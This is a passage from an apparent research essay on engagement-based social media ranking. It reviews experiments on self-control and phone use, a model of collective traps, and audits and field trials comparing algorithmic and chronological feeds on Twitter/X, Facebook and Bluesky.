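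The evidence for the link between quality and trickery is thin. Using a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, Immorlica and colleagues found that tweets whose authors seemed angrier had somewhat more likes (a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed). They treat likes as a sign of quality, but likes are a form of engagement, and anger may simply attract them. The model also assumes that users can judge an item before consuming it. Clickbait works largely because they can't, so real users may end up with a payoff below zero, the point at which the model's users leave.

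### What it costs a user to teach the feed

Users could try to correct the feed by refusing the items they don't want it to learn from. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm recommendation holds this listener for 10 minutes and is worth 6 units to them, while a recommendation of the singer's music holds them for 20 minutes and is worth 4. The algorithm is designed to maximise minutes.

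An occasional refusal does not change the recommendations. If the listener accepts the singer more than half the time, the singer still averages more than 10 minutes per recommendation, so the algorithm does not switch.

What the algorithm plays first also depends on the other listeners. Suppose that 60% of them want calm music and always refuse the singer, while the other 40% accept either. Opening with the singer then yields 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, against 10 for calm music. An algorithm that considers only the next recommendation opens with calm music, and nobody has to refuse. If only 30% want calm music, opening with the singer yields 0.7 × 20 = 14 minutes. The algorithm then opens with the singer, and each listener who wants calm music has to reveal it by refusing.

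In this second case, one refusal is enough because the fans never refuse. By refusing, the listener loses the 4 units that the singer's music would have been worth.

| Recommendations | Always accept the singer | Refuse once, then get calm music |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 40 | 54 |

Steering benefits only listeners who look more than three recommendations ahead. In general, the threshold is the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values. It rises as the two items get closer in value, because the listener then loses less each time they give in.

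A "not interested" button lets the listener give up less, because they can press it and still accept the singer slightly less than half the time. If they accept more often, the algorithm will keep recommending the singer anyway. If pressing the button takes away half a unit, the first recommendation is worth about 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 units instead of nothing, and the threshold falls from 3 to 2.25. The button helps less when the temptation is stronger. If the singer held the listener ten times as long as calm music, the listener could accept only one recommendation in ten, worth 0.4 units on average, which is less than the half unit lost by pressing the button.

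The listener may also have to teach the algorithm more than once. The same person might want to hear the singer on a free evening, when what the algorithm learned during working hours would be wrong. In the model, the user's reflective self can also veto every recommendation. Autoplay removes many of those chances, and trials are needed to show whether steering tools that work would restore them.

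### When competition and lost users discipline a platform

Defenders of the market can reply that a platform that makes its users miserable will lose them, especially if a rival treats them better. Banchio and colleagues examine this argument by modeling a dominant platform and a weaker rival, each of which chooses how much harmful but engaging content to show. Some users consider the harm when choosing a platform, while the rest ignore it, perhaps because of present bias.

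The outcome depends on how many users take the harm into account. The table uses illustrative parameter values from one of Banchio and colleagues' examples, not estimates of any real market.

| Users who heed the harm | Harmful share on the dominant platform without a rival | With a rival | Effect of competition on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | 100% | 100% | None |
| Just above 8% | 70% | Usually 100%, occasionally about 70% | Worse off |
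| Above 14% | 70% | 46% | Better off |

When few users heed the harm, the dominant platform stops trying to keep them and takes as much time as it can from the rest. Those few move to the rival but gain nothing. They have nowhere better to go, so the rival raises its own share of harmful content until they are almost ready to quit.

When just over 8% of users heed the harm, a platform without a rival would limit harmful content enough to keep everyone. With a rival, it would have to limit it much more to be sure of keeping the users who heed the harm, so it usually stops trying to keep them and shows as much harmful content as it can. Above 14%, there are too many of them to lose, and the threat that they will leave protects the other users too. Harmful content disappears only if the platforms are equally good and enough users heed the harm.

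Competition can also lead platforms to make their services more addictive. In the model in *Addictive Platforms* (2022), they do this to take scarce attention from one another, even though people then get less out of joining. Limiting how long people can use a platform may help in that model, because a platform gains little from being more addictive if users can't spend more time on it. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), when a rival switches to addictive content that lengthens sessions but drives people away, the other platform may instead compete by showing fewer ads. Its users would benefit from this, but not from better content.

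If only one platform cleans up its feed, it may immediately lose users' time to others. In the toxic-content experiment, people whose feeds the extension had cleaned spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, an increase of 22%. Larger changes could reduce use more. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking with random posts in an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India with 8 million users, and overall use fell by 35% while exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%. Much of the drop in use probably had nothing to do with toxicity, because random posts are also less relevant.

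Users don't put pressure on platforms to change, but advertisers could, by paying less to appear beside harmful posts. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, many advertisers complained about the content near their ads, and the price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that it had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

Users who leave put the most pressure on a platform to fix its feed when they recognise the harm, have a good alternative and leave early enough for staff to connect their departure with the feed. Heavy users who quit abruptly give little warning, and even retention figures do not show which users would like to leave but stay because everyone they know is still there.

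## Experiments on choosing in advance, self-control and time spent

If people use a feed partly on impulse, they should choose differently when they choose in advance, and some should be willing to pay to restrict their own later use. Researchers can test both predictions without a platform's cooperation, and the earliest tests did not involve feeds.

### A film for tonight or for next week

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, ran two experiments with real choices. In one, people chose between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films, and in the other between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw. They chose either all at once, for several occasions, or one item at a time. As predicted, people picked more highbrow films and prize-draw tickets when they chose everything at once.

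*Applications of Present Bias* (Bushong, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives figures for the film choices. The 24 films included *Four Weddings and a Funeral* (lowbrow) and *Schindler's List* (highbrow). Lowbrow films made up 66% of choices for the same night, 37% for a week later and 29% for two weeks later.

Present bias would explain this pattern. A demanding film takes effort to watch and its benefits come later, so it is more appealing when people choose it in advance. But people who pick several films at once may also want variety, and Read and colleagues predicted and found a greater mix in those choices. Some of the extra highbrow films may therefore reflect a taste for variety rather than impatience. Bushong also mentions that people may be unsure what they will feel like watching in two weeks.

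A feed resembles the one-at-a-time condition because the user decides about each item as it appears. If the film results carry over, the items in a person's viewing history will be less demanding than those the same person would have chosen in advance. Read and colleagues leave open which set of choices is closer to what people "really" want.

### DVDs that customers rent but put off watching

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They used existing records rather than an experiment. The records covered 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, from March to June 2006. Customers could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. They ranked the films they wanted in an online queue, and Quickflix sent the next one whenever a film came back. The queue therefore recorded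 customers' choices for the future, while the order in which they returned films roughly showed which ones they had chosen to watch first.

The researchers asked 145 Americans to rate films on how much they felt they *should* watch them and how much they *wanted* to, then subtracted one rating from the other. They worked out how this score depended on genre, age and other features for the 500 rated films that Quickflix stocked, and used the result to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in its catalogue. The features explained 44% of the variation in the ratings, so the score of any single film is a rough guess.

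Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. The same customer kept a film 2% longer if it was one standard deviation further towards "should". At the extremes, the formula predicts that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Customers also sometimes changed their minds about which film to watch first. In 12% of 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, they returned the second film before the first. This happened in 13.3% of pairs when the first film was the more worthy one and 11.3% when it was the less worthy one. After adjustment for the customer and the films' lengths, the difference was 1.3 percentage points.

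That is far smaller than the difference in the film experiment, partly because the two studies measure different things. Quickflix customers chose the order of films they had already decided to rent, and some must have watched the first film before the second arrived. Even so, only 55% of the customers whose records allowed a separate estimate tended to keep worthier films longer, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

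Plans to rewatch favourites or lend them to friends are unlikely to explain why customers kept worthier films longer, because those films were, if anything, slightly less popular. Milkman and colleagues also found that the delay shrank as customers gained experience. They argue that if putting off documentaries had been a sensible plan, experience would have given customers no reason to stop. The pattern is less consistent across genres. Raters placed documentaries furthest towards "should", but with other features held constant, customers kept them only about 1% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. They kept foreign films 5% longer.

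A streaming service that stores both a watchlist and a viewing history has the same two kinds of evidence as Quickflix. The DVD data suggest that the watchlist and the history will differ in a predictable direction, but that the gap may be modest for most people when nothing is designed to widen it.

### Ranking systems that learn from fast and slow choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) examines software that learns from choices people make without much thought. Psychologists have found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than deliberate ones, so an algorithm trained on snap decisions could show more prejudice than its users would endorse on reflection.

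Agan and colleagues compared two systems on Facebook. The News Feed learns from how people react to friends' posts, which they do fairly automatically. "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, learns from friend requests, which people consider more carefully. They found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

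The News Feed result is striking because users had made a slow choice to befriend these people, and a ranking built on fast choices pushed their posts down. But nobody assigned the two systems at random, and they differ in more than the speed of the behaviour they learn from. For example, one ranks posts and the other ranks people. In July 2025, Agan and colleagues registered online laboratory experiments to test more directly whether the algorithm's error grows as behaviour becomes more automatic.

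Like Kleinberg and colleagues, these researchers treat people's more considered decisions as their preferences, though the Becker Friedman Institute notes in a summary of the research that nobody can be certain what someone truly wants. The Facebook comparison therefore supports the claim that rankings trained on fast and slow behaviour can differ, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary feed consists of temptation goods.

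### Paying people to use their phones less

The most detailed evidence on self-control comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in March and April 2020 and followed them until 26 July. The advertisements did not mention phones or social media, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in the subject. Participants had to own an Android phone and install an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded the app on screen every five seconds. The analysis covers 1,933 people who completed the study.

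The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 on these six apps. 42% said their overall phone use was about right, and almost nobody said it was too little. Those who said it was too much wanted to cut down by 34% on average.

A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn a bonus for using the six apps less over a three-week period. They received $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, which is equivalent to $2.50 for every hour they gave up. They learned about the bonus three weeks before the bonus period began.

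| Period of three weeks | Use of the six apps compared with people who had no bonus |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the bonus | 5 minutes a day less |
| During the bonus | 56 minutes a day less (39%) |
| First three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes a day less |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes a day less |

The 56 minutes show that people valued much of their use at less than $2.50 an hour. The last two rows are evidence of habit formation, in which using the apps less now reduces the desire to use them later. Kleinberg and colleagues left habit formation out of their model.

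The effect could also last for reasons other than habit. Allcott and colleagues mention that people may have learned something about their own use or let online connections lapse.

Before the bonus began, participants predicted quite accurately that it would keep reducing their use after the payments stopped, but they hardly acted on this. Someone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. According to the researchers' model, a fully forward-looking person would have used the apps 16 minutes a day less before the bonus. In the second half of the waiting period, when this early reduction should have been largest, participants cut their use by 2 minutes a day.

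### Limits that people set for themselves

The bonus measured habit but could not measure self-control, because people will cut down for money whether or not they have trouble controlling themselves. To measure self-control, the researchers gave 60% of participants, again chosen at random, a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance. When a limit ran out, the phone closed the app. Some participants could then extend the limit at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

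Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, but 89% of the group set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over the 12 weeks. The limits people chose would have cut their use across all apps by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them, but they often extended the limits.

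Participants also chose between three more weeks of limits and various sums of money, and on average they gave up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% gave up some money, and 20% gave up more than $10. Someone who always did what they planned would have no use for such a commitment device.

People might have set limits merely to please the researchers or because they misunderstood the offer, and other economists have found that both can inflate demand for commitment devices. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, long after the last survey prompt. People who set stricter limits were also more likely to report symptoms of addiction and to say they wanted to use their phones less. Novelty or confusion would not easily produce that pattern. However, the surveys guided people step by step through setting limits that matched their stated ideal use, and the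 researchers expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without that guidance.

When the limits reduced use of the six apps, people spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, about half the time the limits had saved. They also reported slightly more use of the six apps on other devices. The bonus produced no detectable shift to other apps. The drop in use of a few limited apps may therefore overstate how much less time people spend on their phones overall.

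The experiment also tested how well people foresee their own behaviour, an ability the formal model of feeds assumes. Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by an average of 6 minutes a day, or about 4%, although the survey had just reminded them of their recent use. This average error is small, but some participants may have been much further off.

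### How 22 minutes became 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps. They calculated this figure with a model that combines the effect of the limits with the habit that the bonus revealed. In the experiment itself, no group cut its use by 31% because of the limits.

The model treats the apps as a temptation good. At the moment of use, an hour on them looks better by an amount γ than it did beforehand. Past use also builds up a stock of habit, *s*, which evolves as

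s(next period) = ρ × (s + x)

where *x* is current use and ρ is the share of the total that survives into the next three weeks. Each unit of habit raises use by λ units. The bonus results are enough to calculate both numbers.

The reduction in the first three weeks after the bonus was 19.2 minutes, or 0.34 of the 55.9-minute reduction during it. In the model this ratio is λ × ρ. The reduction in the following three weeks was 12.3 minutes, which is the sum of 6.6 minutes carried over from the period just before (0.34 × 19.2) and 19.2ρ minutes left over from the bonus period (0.34 × ρ × 55.9). These add up to 12.3 if ρ is about 0.30, which makes λ about 1.15.

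Now suppose that someone permanently uses the apps one minute a day less. Their stock of habit falls by ρ/(1 − ρ), which lowers their use by a further λρ/(1 − ρ) = 0.49 minutes. That reduction weakens the habit again, and so on. In the long run, the initial minute becomes

1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes

The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, compared with an average of 22 minutes over all 12 weeks. The model assumes that the 24.3 minutes are the whole immediate effect of temptation. Multiplying them by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of the original 153.

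The same data can be used to estimate temptation in dollars. A charge of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day. If demand is linear, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, as the limits did. So γ is about $1.09 an hour, and a tax of that size would reduce use to what people would choose in advance.

### What the estimate depends on

The limits' measured effect in the first three weeks amounts to 16% of original use, about half of the 31%. The rest comes from the habit multiplier.

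The experiment gives a reason for caution about the multiplier. If habits work as the model assumes, the limits should have become more effective as people's habits weakened. With the estimates above, the reduction should have grown from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. The 31% could still be right if motivation faded, but if habits respond differently, the multiplier from the bonus may not apply to self-control.

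Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The limits probably did not remove all temptation, since people could often extend them. The researchers' other estimates of temptation, including those based on the prices people put on the bonus and the limits, ranged from about $1 to $3 an hour, so their main figure is near the bottom of the range. Weighting the sample to look more like the US population also raised the estimate. The participants were younger than average, and 67% had a college degree, compared with 30% of American adults.

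The data come from the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more because of it. It is unclear whether this affected self-control. Participants wanted to cut their use by slightly less in 2020 than they reported for 2019, but they were also less positive about how their phones affected their lives.

In a June policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still put the share at about a third, but they add that platforms have changed considerably since 2020. Short-form video in particular has become far more popular, and its feeds may be among the most engaging parts of social media. The results for participants under 30 were similar to those for the whole group, but the study included nobody under 18. The 31% is therefore an estimate for American adults in 2020 and may not hold for teenagers on TikTok in 2026.

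The effect also varies widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (the original paper gave 26%) and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers inferred this spread from how strict the participants' limits were, so the estimate depends on people knowing how much they need to restrict themselves.

People can overuse social media and still gain from having it, so the 31% doesn't mean they would be better off without it. Most of the unwanted time is worth nearly as much to them as whatever else they would do with it. In the model, the loss from overuse averages half of $1.09 an hour, or about 22 cents a day for 24.3 minutes of excess use. This is close to what people gave up to keep the limits. For 254 million American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates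 that each large platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay.

### Switching accounts off

Some experiments have people deactivate an account for several weeks rather than just limit their use. They usually measure subjective well-being, or how happy, satisfied, anxious or depressed people say they are. Researchers report the effects in standard deviations so they can compare studies that use different questionnaires.

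In a 2020 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks spent an hour less on it each day, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, an extra five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved an index of users' emotional state by about 0.05 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the first improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 53rd, and the second would move them to the 52nd.

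These effects are small, but not trivial for something so simple. According to the brief, the effect of 0.09 is 25% to 40% of the average benefit of psychological programmes such as self-help therapy and group training.

The bonus in the 2020 phone experiment also raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, while the limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both groups improved on a separate scale of addictive behaviour. For instance, they were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones or using them for longer than intended. The overall benefits were two to three times as large for people who had said at the start that they wanted to restrict their use or had scored high on measures of addiction.

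One would expect that last result if the treatments mainly removed unwanted use. Deactivation can't provide such evidence on its own because it removes both messages from friends and videos people wish they had skipped. A small average benefit could mean that social media does most people a little harm, or that large gains from losing the unwanted part slightly outweigh large losses from losing the rest. Someone who feels slightly happier after a month away may also reasonably return for news or professional contacts, which a happiness index doesn't measure.

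### A collective trap

Even when impulse plays no part, people may use a platform more than they would like because everyone else is there. According to the 2026 brief, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that users place a positive value on their own access to social media when they consider it in isolation. Once the researchers counted the harm a platform does to non-users, its overall value turned negative. Some users would prefer that the platform did not exist, but stay because leaving alone would mean missing out.

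The two valuations are compatible, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a student would be $10 a month better off if an app did not exist. Leaving while all their friends stayed would exclude the student, making them $40 a month worse off than if the app did not exist. The student is therefore $30 a month better off staying than leaving alone, and would need to be paid at least that much to leave alone. Yet the same student would pay up to $10 a month for everyone to leave together. An economist who asked only about leaving alone would record a $30 benefit and conclude that the app was good for the student.

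The student's choice to stay is sensible at every moment, and the student would agree with it on reflection. But each person who stays makes it harder for the others to leave. A time limit would not solve this problem, but an agreement might. For example, "Wait Until 8th", an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed.

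The two explanations predict different behaviour.

| What researchers could observe | If people lack self-control | If people are in a collective trap |
|---|---|---|
| Would they limit their own use while others carry on? | Yes, if they know they have a problem | No |
| Do they plan to use the app less next month than they actually do? | Yes | No, because their friends will still be there |
| Would they use it less if their friends left? | Not necessarily | Yes |
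| Would they pay more for a ban on everyone than for a limit on themselves? | Not necessarily | Yes |

By these tests, the phone experiment provides evidence of self-control problems that a trap alone can't explain. People restricted their own use, and paid to keep doing so, while everyone else carried on as before. They also used the apps more than they had predicted. But the experiment did not offer anyone a limit that also applied to their friends, so it can't show how many participants were also in a trap. Bursztyn and colleagues' finding would hold even if everyone used social media exactly as much as they had planned.

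The deactivation results are harder to interpret. If leaving a platform while others stay carries a social cost, trials in which individuals leave will underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving. But people in those trials felt slightly better on average, so any distress from missing out did not outweigh the relief over four or five weeks. This doesn't rule out a trap, since the costs of exclusion may build up slowly or take forms other than unhappiness.

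The two mechanisms can strengthen each other. When one person posts impulsively, their friends have more to read and find it harder to stay away, and the friends' extra use then becomes a habit. The phone experiment left out such effects because its participants were scattered across the country. Allcott and colleagues note that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems will account for more of total use than their model implies.

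Which explanation is right matters for ranking. A feed with less tempting content would help people who lack self-control, but it would do little for someone who stays only because their friends are there. It might even make it harder for that person to leave, because a more pleasant platform gives their friends less reason to leave.

### Time is not ranking

Of the studies described here, only the comparison of Facebook's two systems examines ranking, and it did not alter either system. The others varied when people chose, how long they could use an app, or whether they could use it at all. The people who received a bonus or set limits saw the same kind of feed as everyone else, but for less time.

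The 31% figure therefore doesn't measure how much unwanted use comes from engagement-based ranking. People lost sleep over television and novels before feeds existed, and some would overuse a feed that showed the newest posts first. In the phone experiment, the limits people set would have cut more time from web browsers (10 minutes a day) than from any other app except Facebook (20 minutes). People can use browsers to visit social media sites, but also to visit many pages that no feed has ranked. In the model of wanted and unwanted phases, the experiment estimates how long the overrun lasted in 2020, but not how much shorter it would be with different content.

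In their brief, Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to distinguish design features people would choose in advance from those that make them want to limit their later use.

Researchers could use the same method to test whether engagement-based ranking adds temptation, by assigning people at random to different rankings and letting everyone set limits for the following day. If it does, people who receive that ranking should set stricter limits, or give up more money to keep them. If it only makes the feed better, they should use the feed for longer without wanting stricter limits.

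## Audits and field trials that compare engagement ranking with other feeds

Several research teams have compared rankings directly, though without also letting people set limits on their use. Some ran audits, recording the posts a platform's algorithm picked for real users and comparing them with the posts another rule would have picked. Others ran field trials, randomly assigning people to different feeds and observing what changed. The usual alternative to engagement ranking is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

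### What a chronological feed can reveal

People generally use a platform more when an algorithm ranks the posts. When Andrew Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, the users engaged less (recounted in Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, 2026). In a 2023 trial, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

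By the standard of revealed preference, these users were better off with the algorithm. But in the model of wanted and unwanted phases, a feed can lengthen sessions either by being better or by being harder to leave, and switching to chronological order probably changes both. The switch takes away posts that ranked high because they provoke reactions, but it also buries a friend's only post of the week under forty from a newspaper that publishes all day. Researchers therefore need a second measure besides session length, such as whether people wanted to see the posts or enjoyed the platform.

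The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because earlier ranking affects what appears in it. People tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has already shown them, and authors learn to write what the ranking promotes. Comparing a ranked feed with the newest posts from followed accounts can therefore miss part of what ranking does.

### Political tweets that users would rather not see

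For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and asked them about individual tweets. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, covering the screen so that they didn't see the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in one shuffled list and reported, for each tweet, what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

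Participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed, but they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's small overall advantage must therefore come from its non-political tweets or from a different mix of political and non-political tweets.

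The algorithm's political tweets were also more hostile. Participants judged that 62% of them expressed anger, compared with 52% of the political tweets in the chronological feed, and that 46% expressed animosity towards a political out-group, compared with 38%. Across all tweets, the algorithm's selection made readers feel angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) but also a little happier (by 0.12). Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention and that pleasant feelings should bring people back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that the data did not support.

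The ratings of political tweets are consistent with an algorithm that has learned from reactions people do not endorse. They do not show that the tweets were temptation goods, because temptation goods please people at the time and these tweets mostly made people angrier. Some readers may have wanted to read them without liking them, a distinction drawn by Berridge and Robinson. Others may have wanted to reply, or thought they ought to know what the other side was doing. Participants also gave their opinions just after reading a tweet, whereas the definition of a temptation good depends on what they wanted before they opened the app.

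The researchers also did not compare what each participant engaged with to what that participant wanted. The evidence that people use Twitter more with the algorithm comes from the company's own experiments on other users. The evidence that people want to see less political anger comes from survey answers, which have their own biases. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), for instance, young adults describing an ideal news feed were partly thinking about what others should see.

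The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. About 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Participants rated only the first ten tweets in each feed, at a single point in time, and X has since rebuilt its ranking.

### What happens if stated preferences do the ranking

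Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance, and nobody used the feed.

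Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The simulated feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, raised the share of political tweets from the reader's out-group from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%, and the share from the reader's own side only from 48% to 50%. On Facebook, however, Agan and colleagues found that the ranking that learned from fast reactions favoured the user's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice. If so, a feed that served reflective preferences perfectly could be both calmer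 and more one-sided.

This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, they got much less hostility and no extra like-minded content. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if a platform looked for them among thousands of candidates.

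### Replies to posts that go against a user's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' feeds with their personal values, which are more stable than their opinions about single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and all the recent posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

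They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. Suppose someone ranks four values as caring, dependability, security and tradition, and the feed favours dependability most, then security, tradition and caring. The correlation is −0.2 because the feed moves the person's favourite value to the bottom, although it keeps the other three in order.

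The average correlation between people's values and the values the feed amplified was weak and negative, at −0.15. The correlation between people's values and those in the posts available from accounts they followed was 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, and the ranking then favoured the posts that matched less well.

| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
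|---|---|---|
| All posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the feed amplified, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In the preregistered replication, the mismatch remained for Democrats but became a slight match for Republicans. The gap between the parties is therefore the more reliable finding, and it would be wrong to conclude that X's feed goes against everyone's values.

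Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People like and repost what agrees with their values, but this is less true of replies, especially for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions recorded, but X's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could therefore be shown more of them, reply to those too, and be shown still more. Posts expressing Republican values also attract much of the engagement on X as a whole, which would give Democrats more posts to argue with.

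The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment, and Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

A person's values are also not the same as what they want from a feed. For example, a nurse who values caring most may use X to follow football. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set up feeds around values they chose for that purpose, the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. This is still evidence against the idea that engagement reveals values, but it is weaker evidence than a reversal.

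Little in these findings resembles temptation. The values that X amplified most were following rules, societal security and tradition, which are not usually considered guilty pleasures. Disagreement is a more natural explanation than temptation. In Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), senior author Michael Bernstein argues that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both kinds of engagement as a desire for more.

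Such reactions can also be deliberate. Suppose the cyclist from the earlier example sees a false claim that cyclists pay nothing towards the roads, spends ten minutes finding the figures, and posts a correction. The next day the cyclist is glad to have done it, but would still rather not see such claims. The cyclist may have replied out of civic duty, and treating the reply as a request for more such claims would be a mistake. Teenagers interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described similar experiences, in which engaging with material out of concern or to support someone brought them more of it.

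A time limit would help someone who cannot stop arguing, but the cyclist has no self-control problem and needs a platform that interprets replies better. X may have moved in that direction. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed. According to Bier, X began giving predicted replies 15 times more weight in July when the post came from a friend, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The statement quoted by 404 Media does not explain how X measured this. If Bier is right, the feed has changed considerably since the 2024 data were collected.

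### Three feeds on Bluesky

Audits compare what feeds contain, but to show how people respond to a feed over weeks, researchers have to control it. They can do this on the social network Bluesky, which lets outsiders build rankings that its users can adopt. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited about 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They assigned each user to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the American election of November 2024.

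One group had a chronological feed, and another had an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the large platforms. The third had a "diversified extremity" feed, which also used predicted engagement but ranked constructive posts higher and ranked toxic posts and posts from people who post extremely often lower.

The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content the most. These rose by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed, according to *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, a news release from Brady's university, Northwestern. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Kellogg Insight at Northwestern's business school, reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply mainly to outrage.

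After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The scale covered whether they enjoyed using Bluesky, found the experience positive and fulfilling, looked forward to engaging with its content and intended to keep using it. Two of these items concern the future, so the answers are closer to a reflective judgement than a like is. But Brady and colleagues had listed enjoyment as an exploratory outcome. The news release also reports the difference only for the weeks after the election, when many users of left-leaning Bluesky may have been tired of politics.

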